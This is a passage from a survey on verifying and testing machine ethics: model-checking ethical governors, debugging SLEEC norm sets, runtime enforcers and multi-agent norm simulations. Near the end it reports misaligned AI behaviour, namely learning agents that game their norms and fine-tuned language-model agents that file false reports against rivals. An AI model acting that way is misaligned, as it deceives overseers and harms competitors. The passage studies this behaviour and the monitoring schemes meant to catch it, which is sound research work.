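Two tasks tie on a measure if both are good enough, for instance if both keep the human beyond a set distance from the danger. An earlier design combined all the measures into a single score. Bremner and colleagues dropped it because people found the score hard to interpret and because arbitrary numbers can make the search space infinite. In the new design, the model checker doesn't need distances, since the verification environment reports only whether the first task is better, the second is better or neither is, for each measure and pair of tasks.

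Write x ≺ y for "x is better than y", with the subscript h for the human's safety, o for the objective and r for the robot's safety. The properties, as Bremner and colleagues explain them in words, are then

- first law: □(B current(t₁) → ¬(t₂ ≺ₕ t₁))
- second law: □(B current(t₁) ∧ t₂ ≺ₒ t₁ → t₁ ≺ₕ t₂)
- third law: □(B current(t₁) ∧ t₂ ≺ᵣ t₁ → t₁ ≺ₕ t₂ ∨ t₁ ≺ₒ t₂)

The third formula, for example, means that the robot takes the task that is more dangerous for itself only if the alternative is worse for the human or for the robot's orders. The paper prints the formula for the first law in a different form, which forbids the robot to choose a task that is safer for the human than the alternative. A robot that obeyed the law would therefore fail the check. Since the check succeeded, this is presumably a misprint. Someone has to read the property as carefully as the program, because a model checker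 will prove or refute whatever formula it is given.

| Candidate tasks | Inputs allowed | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | All | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | All | Not known | Stopped after a week |
| Three | Consistent orderings only | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Bremner and colleagues also checked that the robot eventually chooses some task. With three tasks and no restriction on the inputs, AJPF soon found a counterexample. The environment could report, say, that the first task beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. No task is then best, so the program selects none. Real distances cannot form such a circle, so Bremner and colleagues restricted the environment to consistent orderings. Of the 27 possible sets of results for one measure and three tasks, 8 are inconsistent. With this restriction, they could prove all four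 properties. They justify the restriction with informal proofs in a supplement, using, for example, the fact that if x is closer to a danger than y, and y is closer than z, then x is closer than z.

They consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. But when the robot rescued the human in their experiments, it compared five: the two objects in the arena and the three interception points. The exhaustive search therefore did not cover the decision that mattered most. The gap is probably harmless, since the governor selects a task only if it beats each alternative separately, and the three properties then follow for any number of tasks. But this argument is about the rule, and does not establish that the program applies the rule correctly to five tasks.

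The check also applied to a Java model that software had extracted from the robot's Python code. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend a checker that works directly on the Python code.

### Following the theory and getting the right answer

Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property. The first is that the program implements its ethical theory correctly, which often means that it always takes the least bad option according to the theory. The second is that the rules themselves are right, which developers test by choosing scenarios and checking that the agent does what it should in each. The proofs about Asimov's laws are of the first kind, and Dennis and Fisher stress that these proofs did not show whether the laws match anybody's values. The check that the aircraft lands on a road only when it has no field to land in is of the second kind.

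An agent can pass a check that it follows its programmed principle and still fail a check of how it acts in particular scenarios. The smart home that would not evacuate was applying the principle of double effect as its program defined it. Only a scenario check, such as whether it evacuates in every fire by day or night, would have revealed the problem.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, provide a more troubling case, because both the program and its priorities look sound. Their "consequence engine" predicts the outcome of each action available to a robot and keeps the actions that are best for humans, then narrows these down to the ones that are best for the robot. In one set of checks, they ran the engine on its own, with four actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in a hole, the robot in the hole, a human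 in a collision or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. AJPF proved that

□(B selected(a₁) ∧ B outcome(a₁, human in hole) → B outcome(aᵢ, human in hole))

for each of the other actions aᵢ. In words, the engine selects an action that leaves a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every alternative.

They also used the engine to control a robot on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. Two people each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. The robot always reached its goal, and the first person never fell in. The second fell in with a probability of 0.71875, according to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The robot had moved to the far corner, near its goal, before either person was visibly in danger. The hole then lay between the robot and the second person, so it could no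 longer help.

No single choice violated the engine's priorities. The engine predicts only one action ahead, so it could not predict that a harmless move would later leave it with only bad options. Dennis and colleagues list this among the engine's limits. An agent proven to always take the least bad option can therefore still cause frequent disasters, if its own earlier choices leave it with only bad options.

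### What the proofs take for granted

All these results depend on the labels and predictions that the agent receives. Bremner and colleagues' simulator assumes that a human walks in a straight line towards an object and stops within half a metre of the robot. If a real person steps around the robot and walks on into danger, the robot may still have satisfied all three formulas, because the formulas compare predicted outcomes. In the experiments, the robot mispredicted walking times and reached the human from the side instead of head-on, though it still stopped the human in time.

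The thresholds also lie outside the proof. In most of the trials, the governor treated anything within 1.5 metres of the dangerous object as too close. In a trial with a threshold of 1 metre and the rule that favours longer waits, the robot stopped the human much closer to the danger. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers encode part of the robot's ethics. Since the checker doesn't work with distances, it can't help anyone choose between 1 metre and 1.5 metres.

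Computing demand is a more practical obstacle. Going from two tasks to three multiplied the number of states by about 1,400 and the time by more than 5,000, even after Bremner and colleagues had excluded the inconsistent inputs. This rapid growth is called *state explosion*. One pair of tasks has 27 possible results on the three main measures, so three tasks, which form three pairs, have 27³ = 19,683 combinations. The five tasks in the rescue form ten pairs, with about 200 trillion combinations before removing the inconsistent ones. Designers can reduce these numbers by giving the agent fewer and coarser distinctions, but it then has less information for making moral judgements.

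### Several agents at once

Two robots with 1,192 states each can have up to 1.4 million combined states, so checking a whole system in one search soon becomes impractical. Dennis and colleagues instead check each agent separately and combine the results by logical deduction. In one example, one robot searches for earthquake survivors and another lifts rubble. They proved that the searcher sends a message if it believes it has found someone, and that the lifter frees the person if it receives such a message. If every message arrives, it follows that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe that person is free.

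This works well when each agent's duty fits neatly onto the next one's, but a group can also fail ethically in other ways. Suppose two robots, each running a verified governor, see two people in danger and both go to the same person. Each robot takes the best option according to its own prediction, but the other person gets no help. Proofs about the individual robots would not reveal this. The designers would have to state a property of the pair, such as that everyone either robot could have reached gets help, and give the robots a way to divide the work. In 2023, Dennis listed reasoning about several agents and about sequences of actions among the open questions.

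In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, Mermet considers the case where moral rules conflict and an ethical rule determines which comes first. He derives a set of formal properties from the ethical rule, so proving that an agent's behaviour has these properties shows that it follows the rule. The proof still concerns one agent's conduct, and the two rescuers could both pass this test.

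### Agents that run on language models

A BDI agent suits model checking because its beliefs are entries in a list and its rules are lines of code. A language model has no such list, so the belief operator B has nothing definite to refer to, and the reasons the model writes down may not be what produced its decision. Nor can a model checker feasibly branch over every possible input. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word messages, and checking 1.7 million states for the Asimov governor took about three days.

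Dennis and Fisher wrote in 2024 that formally verifying systems that learn their ethics purely from data may be beyond current capabilities, and pointed to testing as an alternative. Tests can estimate how often a language model misbehaves in situations like those tested, but a small change in wording can greatly change its behaviour, as one extra sentence seems to have done for Vaid's agents.

In 2026, people can verify mainly the ordinary code around the language model. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends using explicit rules for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems, because people can then verify and explain the choices. Learned components would handle tasks that are hard to express as rules, such as recognising objects in images. Following this advice, a designer could let a language model describe the situation and leave the decision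 to a rule-based program.

A model checker can then treat the language model as a sensor that might report anything. Suppose the language model labels each of two landing sites with any combination of the aircraft's four original concerns: harm to people, to animals, to the aircraft itself and to property. There are 16 possible sets of labels for each site and 256 for both, so a checker could easily go through them all. It could prove that the aircraft always chooses the site that is less bad according to the labels, but not that the labels are true. If the language model describes a crowded field as empty, the aircraft may land there.

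The traffic agents that Yehia and colleagues described in 2026 come close to this design. They must obey a norm whenever a score between 1 and 100 falls below a threshold. If ordinary code enforces the threshold, a checker could confirm for all 100 scores that an agent breaks the norm only when its score reaches the threshold. However, the moral judgement is in the score, which comes from the language model.

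Other recent designs make the judgement itself explicit. Dyoub and Lisi's medicine robot (2025) and Assadi and Inverardi's curtain robot (2026) both use fuzzy rules to make decisions. People can search these written rules for gaps and contradictions, as Dyoub and Lisi did, but somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

Dennis and Fisher suggest a compromise for agents that adapt to their users. The agent could learn a user's values from experience but store them as explicit rules or rankings. After each change, it would recheck itself on a set of standard scenarios and flag any preference that seemed contrary to standard ethics. This would reveal that a smart home had learned to put electricity bills before evacuation, provided the scenarios included a fire at night.

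## Checking a set of norms before and during use

An agent proven to follow its rules will follow them even if they are bad. When lawyers, ethicists, users and engineers write rules for the same system, two rules can conflict in a situation that none of them considered. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines five flaws in sets of SLEEC rules. Most of the examples below are adapted from the paper's rules for a care robot.

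| Flaw | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request; do not open them within 40 minutes of a request | Any request leads to a violation |
| Situational conflict | Call for help within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm; do not call for 4 minutes if a fallen user declines help | The rules clash if both events happen close together |
| Redundancy | Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request; signal as soon as a request comes; open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal | The last two rules already guarantee the first |
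| Over-restrictiveness | Call support within 10 minutes of a fall; leave the user within 15 minutes of the call | The robot can't stay for 30 minutes after the fall, as it is meant to |
| Insufficiency | Open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed | The robot has no duty to open them on an undressed user, but nothing forbids it |

A rule in vacuous conflict can never apply in a system that obeys all its rules. Redundant rules do no harm at first, but they can come into conflict if someone later changes one and forgets the others.

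### From principles to rules

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process for writing and checking SLEEC rules. Its example is ALMI, a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and calls for help after a fall or a fire.

The developers first list what the robot can detect and do. Stakeholders then choose the principles that matter, such as autonomy, and find a *proxy* for each, something concrete that the robot can check. The proxy for autonomy is the user's assent, which the robot can detect by voice recognition. The stakeholders write rules based on these proxies.

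| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is occupied: remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | |
| R3 | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not assent: do not call for 4 minutes |

An exception, called a *defeater*, can replace the response, as in R1 and R3, or cancel it. A rule can have several defeaters, which makes their meaning harder to determine. Earlier formalisations treated "unless" as "or", so "open the curtains unless she is undressed" became "the curtains open or she is undressed". Assadi and Inverardi point out that this leads to inconsistencies once there is a second "unless", because one long "or" is not equivalent to two shorter ones joined by "and". They give each exception its own response instead.

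That still leaves open when a later exception applies. For Calinescu and colleagues, the outermost exception determines the response. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, apply an exception only if all the earlier ones hold too. One of their rules is for a robot that supervises exercise in a rehabilitation centre. When a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise, with three exceptions:

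1. If she did too few repetitions, encourage her.
2. If the robot has already encouraged her, ask what she wants to do.
3. If the exercises have caused physical problems, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

Suppose a patient completes every repetition and hurts herself. Exception 1 does not hold, so under De Sanctis and colleagues' formula the robot shows her the next exercise. If the outermost applicable exception took priority instead, the robot would alert the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot could tell injury from a lack of motivation, and they leave severe problems to the robot's main program. But a nurse who approved the rule in plain English could easily have understood it to require an alert in this case.

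### Two complementary checks

Calinescu and colleagues recommend two methods for checking the finished rules. The first translates the rules into a process algebra, a notation for how processes interact over time, and uses a model checker to find conflicts and redundancies between pairs of rules. It would therefore miss the redundancy in the first table, where the first rule follows from the other two together but from neither alone.

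The other method, a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC, checks the whole set. It treats the rules as defining a set of acceptable histories, where a history is a timed sequence of events and measurements. Four of the five flaws then come down to whether a certain kind of history exists:

- Rule r is in vacuous conflict if no history obeys every rule and triggers r.
- Rule r is redundant if no history obeys all the other rules and breaks r.
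- The set is over-restrictive if no history obeys every rule and achieves a stated purpose.
- The set is insufficient if some history obeys every rule and still includes a stated harm.

A solver either finds such a history or proves that none exists. The editor described in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) then translates the result into readable form and highlights the cause of the flaw, so a lawyer or ethicist can see what to change. The last two checks work only for purposes and harms that stakeholders have written down.

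Situational conflicts are harder to find because the solver has to identify a situation from which *every* continuation breaks a rule. LEGOS-SLEEC looks for a required action that is prohibited throughout its time window. This method misses some conflicts because they arise indirectly.

### When a user refuses help during a fire

The pairwise check reveals a conflict between ALMI's rules R2 and R3. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, so R3 forbids a call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3, so the robot must break one of the rules. With the times in Calinescu and colleagues' table, the conflict arises only if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall, because a later alarm leaves time to call after the ban ends. However, they describe this window as three minutes.

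LEGOS-SLEEC finds a second flaw in R3. An unconscious person cannot assent, so R3 forbids the robot to call for help for four minutes and doesn't require it to call afterwards. Calinescu and colleagues repair both flaws in a revised rule, R3′, whose exception applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The exception forbids a call for one minute instead of four. The robot also needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

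The repair does not quite remove the conflict. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, the robot has not yet called at minute 1, and the user then falls and refuses help. R3′ forbids a call until minute 2, which is the deadline under R2. This is still a situational conflict by Feng and colleagues' definition. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid the conflict, but R2 allows the robot to wait.

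The shorter ban also applies when there is no fire, so the robot now has to respect a refusal for only one minute. An exception for fires would have solved the problem without weakening the user's autonomy. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority over R3′ when they describe how to implement the rules, but this priority is not in the rules themselves.

The last step is to check a model of the robot's design against the rules. In the ALMI example, the engineers had let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checker produced a run in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the call for help comes after five minutes instead of four.

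### How many flaws the checks found

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on 233 rules from nine case studies, including care robots, a self-driving car and a drone that treats tree diseases. Eight stakeholders wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They had already reviewed the rules by hand, which probably explains why the tool found no vacuous conflicts.

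The checks found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency. That makes 68 flaws, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The stakeholders dismissed six further warnings of insufficiency as spurious. Each case study took less than a minute to check.

The conflicts were easy to overlook because each involved two or three rules and arose only for particular values of two or three of the 20 to 33 measures the system tracked. But insufficiency was the most common flaw, and 60% of the repairs added a rule. The stakeholders' main problem was therefore missing rules, which the tool could reveal only when someone had stated the harm to be prevented.

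All the stakeholders were co-authors of the paper, though they did not help develop the tool. The study had no control group, so we don't know how many of these flaws a second careful reading would have found.

In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) start from stakeholders' goals, each linked to a value, and translate them automatically into SLEEC rules. They do this because a list of conflicting rules does not show which values are at stake. They applied the method to sensors that monitor a patient's health. LEGOS-SLEEC found a conflict when a patient restricts her consent during outdoor monitoring, because one rule stops the monitoring and another requires it to continue. Since each rule came from a goal, they could trace this to a conflict between her autonomy and the detection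 of health risks.

### Checking norms against stakeholders' requirements

SLEEC rules govern what an agent does. The norms of a sociotechnical system also bind people, such as a physician who ought to log out of a shared computer. Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2016), in *Revani*, check whether a set of norms gives stakeholders what they require. Engineers usually try to show that requirements follow from the software's mechanisms and some assumptions about its surroundings. Revani adds norms:

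assumptions, mechanisms, norms ⊢ requirements

where ⊢ means "together guarantee". A mechanism might be that the right password logs a physician in, and an assumption that nobody can be logged in during a power cut.

One requirement is that a physician who opens a patient's record eventually logs out:

AG(record opened → AF logged out)

A means "on every possible branch of events", G "always" and F "eventually". A model checker finds a branch in which the physician opens the record, does other things and never logs out. The designers then add a norm under which the physician has a commitment to the hospital to log out. The requirement now holds if they consider only branches in which people keep their norms. They can also include branches with violations to see which requirements fail when someone breaks a norm. The hospital can then see which norms it most needs people to keep.

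If the norms block something that stakeholders need, designers using Revani can relax them by widening an authorization, reducing a commitment or narrowing a prohibition. For example, a hospital might let physicians share a patient's information with colleagues while still forbidding them to publish it online. Each relaxation allows more behaviour, so the designers must check again that it hasn't broken a privacy requirement.

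### Comparing trade-offs

Two acceptable sets of norms can involve different trade-offs. *KONT* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2017) compares them on *liveness*, meaning that good things eventually get done, and *safety*, meaning that bad things never happen. Because people can break norms, both definitions allow failures as long as someone is held accountable for them.

The comparison depends on the circumstances, or *operating mode*. For example, unconscious patients cannot consent in an emergency, so an authorization that requires their consent is useless. One set of norms is at least as safe as another if it includes every prohibition of an undesired outcome that is in force under the other. The test for liveness is the same, but with commitments to desired outcomes instead of prohibitions.

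Kont also provides patterns for building a set of norms. Three of them link a technical control, such as logging in, to an outcome:

- *Gateway* authorizes someone who meets the control to bring about a desired outcome.
- *Achievement* commits them to bringing it about.
- *Guard* prohibits an undesired outcome when the control holds.

Two more patterns are *progress*, which adds a stronger commitment, and *fortify*, which adds a stronger prohibition. For example, a hospital that forbids physicians to disclose patients' information could fortify this prohibition by also forbidding them to consult colleagues about that information. This would better protect patients' privacy, but physicians could not get colleagues' advice when they needed it.

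Kafalı and colleagues scored the norms of two hospitals for liveness and safety. The strict hospital never lets outside physicians operate, and the relaxed one lets them help when normal practice breaks down. Liveness is the share of 48 possible procedures that the norms allow. Safety is the share of allowed procedures that do not involve outside physicians.

| Mode | Strict: liveness | Strict: safety | Relaxed: liveness | Relaxed: safety |
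|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practice | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Medical emergency | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Server failure | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

The relaxed norms have no downside in regular practice. In an emergency, they allow 35 procedures instead of 5, but outside physicians perform most of them. The safety score counts each procedure by an outside physician as bad, even if it saves the patient's life.

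### Consistent because nothing happens

When the server fails, the strict hospital gets a perfect score for safety because it does not operate on anyone. (The printed formula would give 1 − 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.) A condition is met *vacuously* when the situation it concerns never arises. For example, "The phone rings for every urgent call" is vacuously true of a phone that never receives an urgent call.

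Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, with rules for a system that infers people's mental health from their spending. The rules cover consent, withdrawal, identifying data and fairness. Under another rule, an oversight agent counts as ethical only if every system it supervises obeys the rest of the rules. A solver found the rules consistent and produced an example that satisfied them all. In this example, the system collected and used no data, nobody withdrew, and the oversight agent supervised nothing.

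Adedeji and colleagues therefore tested specific scenarios. For each rule, they described a violation, such as collecting data without valid consent, and the solver found every one impossible. This is weak evidence, because each scenario contradicted a rule already given to the solver. A more informative test showed that the system may collect data if it meets all the requirements, so the rules do not forbid every action.

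More tests of this kind would be worthwhile. Under the printed rules, a participant who withdraws from a study can never rejoin it, because her consent stays invalid forever. The rules also record whether a person's consent is valid but not which system she gave it to, so withdrawing from one study would end her consent to all of them. A list of forbidden scenarios would reveal neither problem, because the rules forbid too much. LEGOS-SLEEC's check for over-restrictiveness could find both if the stated purposes included letting people rejoin a study and letting them leave one study without leaving the others.

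### Enforcing rules during operation

Checking a set of rules in advance doesn't make a robot obey them. De Sanctis and colleagues connected their nine rules for the rehabilitation robot to a separate program, the *enforcer*, that runs alongside the robot's own software:

1. A monitor turns sensor data into the conditions that the rules mention, such as "the room is too warm" for 26°C or more.
2. The enforcer works out which rules apply and what they require.
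3. An executor translates each requirement into tasks for the robot.
4. The robot carries out these tasks in place of what it had planned.

The enforcer checks for conditions that trigger a rule and then replaces the robot's plan. It does not inspect every action the robot is about to take, so a harmful action that no rule covers would go ahead.

De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 tests with random conditions. The enforcer issued the right instructions in all of them, taking 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of this, and most of the rest was spent passing data between programs. In further tests with artificial rule sets, the evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It was still only about 15 milliseconds for a set about as large as the biggest in Feng and colleagues' case studies, so speed is not an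 obstacle for a care robot.

The tests supplied the conditions directly, so they did not show whether the robot can recognise, say, that a patient has hurt herself. The prototype also doesn't yet enforce time limits, although one rule gives the robot five minutes to wake a patient for a meal before it must alert a nurse.

The tests took their expected answers from the rules themselves, so a faulty rule would pass. One of the nine rules seems to be faulty. If a patient who values privacy is in a room that is too warm, the robot should ask whether it may leave the door open. But the printed rule makes an exception that tells the robot to do nothing if it has *not* asked for permission. It therefore never asks, and the training session never starts. Presumably the exception should apply when the robot *has* already asked. Four experts had reviewed the rules, and three of them had suggested or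 adjusted changes to this one.

An enforcer also needs control over the agent. A rehabilitation centre can install one in its own robot but not in the phone agents of visiting relatives. In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz propose an alternative mechanism that changes the sanctions attached to norms while the system is running, to help it achieve its overall objectives. Agents can still break a norm if they accept the sanction.

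### What nobody has verified yet

The 2020 agenda called for proof that a specification meets its stakeholders' requirements under a given systemic posture, such as maximin. None of these tools provides this proof. Revani assumes that the requirements are consistent with one another, but a posture matters most when they conflict. De Sanctis and colleagues label each clause of their rules with the principles it supports or harms, but the enforcer does not use the labels. In Calinescu and colleagues' process, stakeholders who disagree can revise the rules, or cancel the agent if they still can't agree, but the process does not specify how much each person's view should count.

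The two hospitals illustrate what is missing. Suppose, as Kafalı and colleagues do not, that the liveness score measures how well the norms serve patients who need surgery, and the safety score how well they serve patients who want no outsiders involved. In an emergency, the results are:

| Hospital | Need surgery | Want no outsiders | Sum | Worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
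| Relaxed | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

A utilitarian would choose the strict norms, while maximin and egalitarianism favour the relaxed ones. A model checker that examines one hospital at a time cannot reach either conclusion, because applying a posture means comparing specifications. Someone would have to score every candidate set of norms for every group of stakeholders, on scales that are comparable across groups, and estimate how often people would break each norm. Even then, a proof that the relaxed norms are the maximin choice would cover only the candidates scored. A third set of norms that let outside physicians operate under supervision might serve both groups better.

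## Testing ethics in simulated societies of agents

A model checker can show that a hospital's norms protect patients' privacy as long as physicians follow them, and what can go wrong if they don't. It does not show how many physicians will follow them, which depends partly on what they see others do. For example, if a phone rings in a library and nobody scowls, the next agent has less reason to silence its phone. Checking the norms with a fixed probability for each violation would miss this effect, because the probabilities would change as the agents learned.

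Researchers fill a simulated system with agents that choose, react to one another and learn, and they record what happens. The results don't prove how the agents would behave in untested runs, but they can reveal patterns that nobody programmed. In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, Alqithami (2025) calls such a pattern a "negative emergent norm" if agents keep violating a norm above a set rate even though no single agent's policy contains the violation. Collusion and hoarding are typical cases.

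### The loop and the measures

*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* describes a typical simulation loop, with cars that meet at a junction:

1. Context: the agent looks around and checks whether its next move could cause a conflict.
2. Action: it usually does what has worked best so far, but sometimes tries something at random. It experiments less as it gains experience.
3. Sanction: it receives a payoff that depends on what both agents did. In other simulations, this step includes praise or penalties from other agents.
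4. Learning: it adjusts its estimate of what the action is worth.
5. Sharing: it passes its experience on to newcomers that have the same goals.

The learning step is

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × payoff

Suppose α is 0.2 and an agent starts by valuing "drive on" at 0. A near-collision with a payoff of −10 lowers the estimate to −2, and another lowers it to −3.6. Each rule starts as a neutral "may" and, without any announcement from a central authority, becomes an obligation if the action keeps turning out well or a prohibition if it keeps turning out badly.

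A norm that emerges like this can be unfair. If cars on a busy main road always have right of way, a car on the side road may wait indefinitely. The framework therefore adds guilt, equal to −β × max(other's cost − own cost − c, 0), where c is the inequality an agent tolerates. If the other car's cost from waiting is 12 so far, the agent's own is 3 and c is 5, the guilt is −4β. Guilt builds up over repeated encounters until the agent gives way. This works only if agents know each other's costs.

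Researchers then judge the simulated society by measures such as these:

- welfare: the total or average of how well its members fare
- inequality: often the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same and approaches 1 if one member of a large society has everything
- minimum experience: how the worst-off member fares
- robustness: how long something good lasts
- recovery: how quickly the system gets over something bad, which Murukannaiah and colleagues call resilience

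No single measure is enough, since a society in which everyone is equally hungry has a perfect Gini index. Recovery gets the least attention in the studies below. Alqithami measured part of it with a monitoring layer that detects violations and responds by changing agents' rewards or policies. When attackers disrupted the system, the layer took a median of 71 steps to detect a violation. Across 324 settings, it reduced the share of compromised interactions by a median of 11.9%, but its effects on inequality were mixed.

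### Making civility pay

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, asked how to get learning agents to adhere to a moral value that conflicts with their interests. In their example, two agents walk to their destinations every day, and a piece of rubbish blocks one of them. That agent can shove it aside at once, perhaps into the other agent, or push it to a wastebasket. Agents lose 1 point for each step on the way and 3 points if the rubbish hits them. The table gives the average return to the left agent, then the right.

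| | Right agent civil | Right agent uncivil |
|---|---|---|
| Left agent civil | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
| Left agent uncivil | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

Each agent does better by being uncivil, whatever the other does. Mutual incivility is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a game a sequential moral dilemma if at least one equilibrium violates the value even though all the agents could respect it.

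Mutual civility gives each player 5.30 and mutual incivility gives each 5.45, so both would lose by cooperating, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both would gain. Mutual incivility also has the highest total payoff and the highest minimum, so a utilitarian or maximin agent that considered only these payoffs would shove the rubbish too, and would need some other reason to be civil.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add it to the rewards. They represent a value by a set of norms, each with a penalty for violation, and a function that scores how praiseworthy an action is. An agent's reward becomes

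original reward − penalties + praise

The dilemma disappears if, for every agent, the worst return from acting ethically is higher than the best return from acting otherwise. In the original game, the worst return from civil behaviour is 4.37 and the best from uncivil behaviour is 6.38, so the penalties and rewards must outweigh a difference of 2.01. The designers set the penalty for throwing rubbish at someone and the reward for using the wastebasket at 10 each. The agents then learned by trial and error over 3,000 simulated days.

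| Rewards | Steps per trip | Days when someone gets hurt | Days when rubbish reaches a wastebasket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.68 | 63% | 13% |
| With penalty | 4.05 | 0% | 45% |
| With penalty and praise | 4.08 | 0% | 100% |

The penalty ended the violence, but the agents tidied up reliably only when they also earned praise for it. The extra tidying added just 0.03 steps per trip.

These results mainly confirm a theorem by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that, with suitable penalties and praise, every equilibrium is ethical as long as ethical behaviour is possible. The theorem requires someone who controls the rewards of every agent, but in an open system each agent's owner sets those. Learning can also go wrong in ways that an equilibrium calculation does not cover. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, warns that penalties do not guarantee what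 an agent learns, and studies agents that game their norms instead of following them.

### Learning norms under maximin

In the civility game, the designers decided which actions deserved praise. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024), Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri let the agents work this out from how actions affect whoever is worst off. They did not want agents to learn norms just by copying a society, because its existing norms might be exploitative.

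RAWL·E agents live on a grid with berries. Four agents at a time can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent, and they die if their health runs out. In one scenario, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the other, each agent has an allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. An agent's well-being is the number of steps it has left to live, given its health and the berries it carries.

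After each action, a RAWL·E agent compares the lowest well-being in the society before and after. Under the paper's formula, it rewards itself if the minimum rose and punishes itself if the minimum fell. But everyone's health declines at every step, so the minimum would often fall whatever the agent did. The experiments use a fairer rule, which gives the agent +0.4 for raising the minimum, −0.4 for passing up a chance to raise it and 0 otherwise.

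A behaviour counts as a norm once 90% of the society has adopted it, which with four agents means all of them. One norm that emerged was to throw a berry if you are in good health, have some berries and a neighbour is doing badly. The comparison group was learning agents without the self-sanction. The table gives averages over 2,000 episodes of at most 50 steps.

| Measure | Tall and short: baseline | Tall and short: RAWL·E | Allotments: baseline | Allotments: RAWL·E |
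|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Minimum well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

On the allotments, maximin halved inequality, raised the minimum by half, and increased total well-being by 16%. The gains in survival were negligible. Woodgate and colleagues cite higher berry consumption as evidence of greater welfare, but that difference was not statistically significant in either scenario.

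The rewards explain much of this. A baseline agent earned 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. A RAWL·E agent earned 0.8 for eating, but throwing a berry that raised the minimum earned it 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Agents rewarded more for giving than for eating unsurprisingly gave more. More interestingly, their giving did not reduce the society's total. However, the experiment had no agents that rewarded themselves for raising the total, so we can't tell whether the benefit came from maximin specifically or would have come from any concern for others. It also didn't test mixed societies, where selfish agents could live off generous ones.

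The printed settings can't all be right, either. An agent that starts with a health of 5.0 and loses 0.01 per step could go 500 steps without eating, yet whole societies evidently died before step 50.

### Agents that report one another

Agents built on language models are usually already trained when they join a platform, so the platform cannot simply adjust their rewards, but it can let them police one another. In a July 2026 study by Ye and Steinhardt, agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished the same lake for 15 rounds. They had to follow norms adapted from real policies, such as Meta's advertising rules, and could report rivals for violations.

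The agents fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code appeared honest or dishonest depending on their incentives. They filed their false reports in the marketing and chatbot simulations, where removing any competitor helps. In the lake simulation their reports were mostly accurate, presumably because an agent that overfishes takes fish from everyone else.

Ye and Steinhardt compared five schemes for handling reports. Four of them use a verifier, a small language model that reads the accused agent's recent actions. The scores below are for the fine-tuned agents and measure how well each scheme removes bad agents while sparing good ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

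| Scheme | Response to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Remove the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
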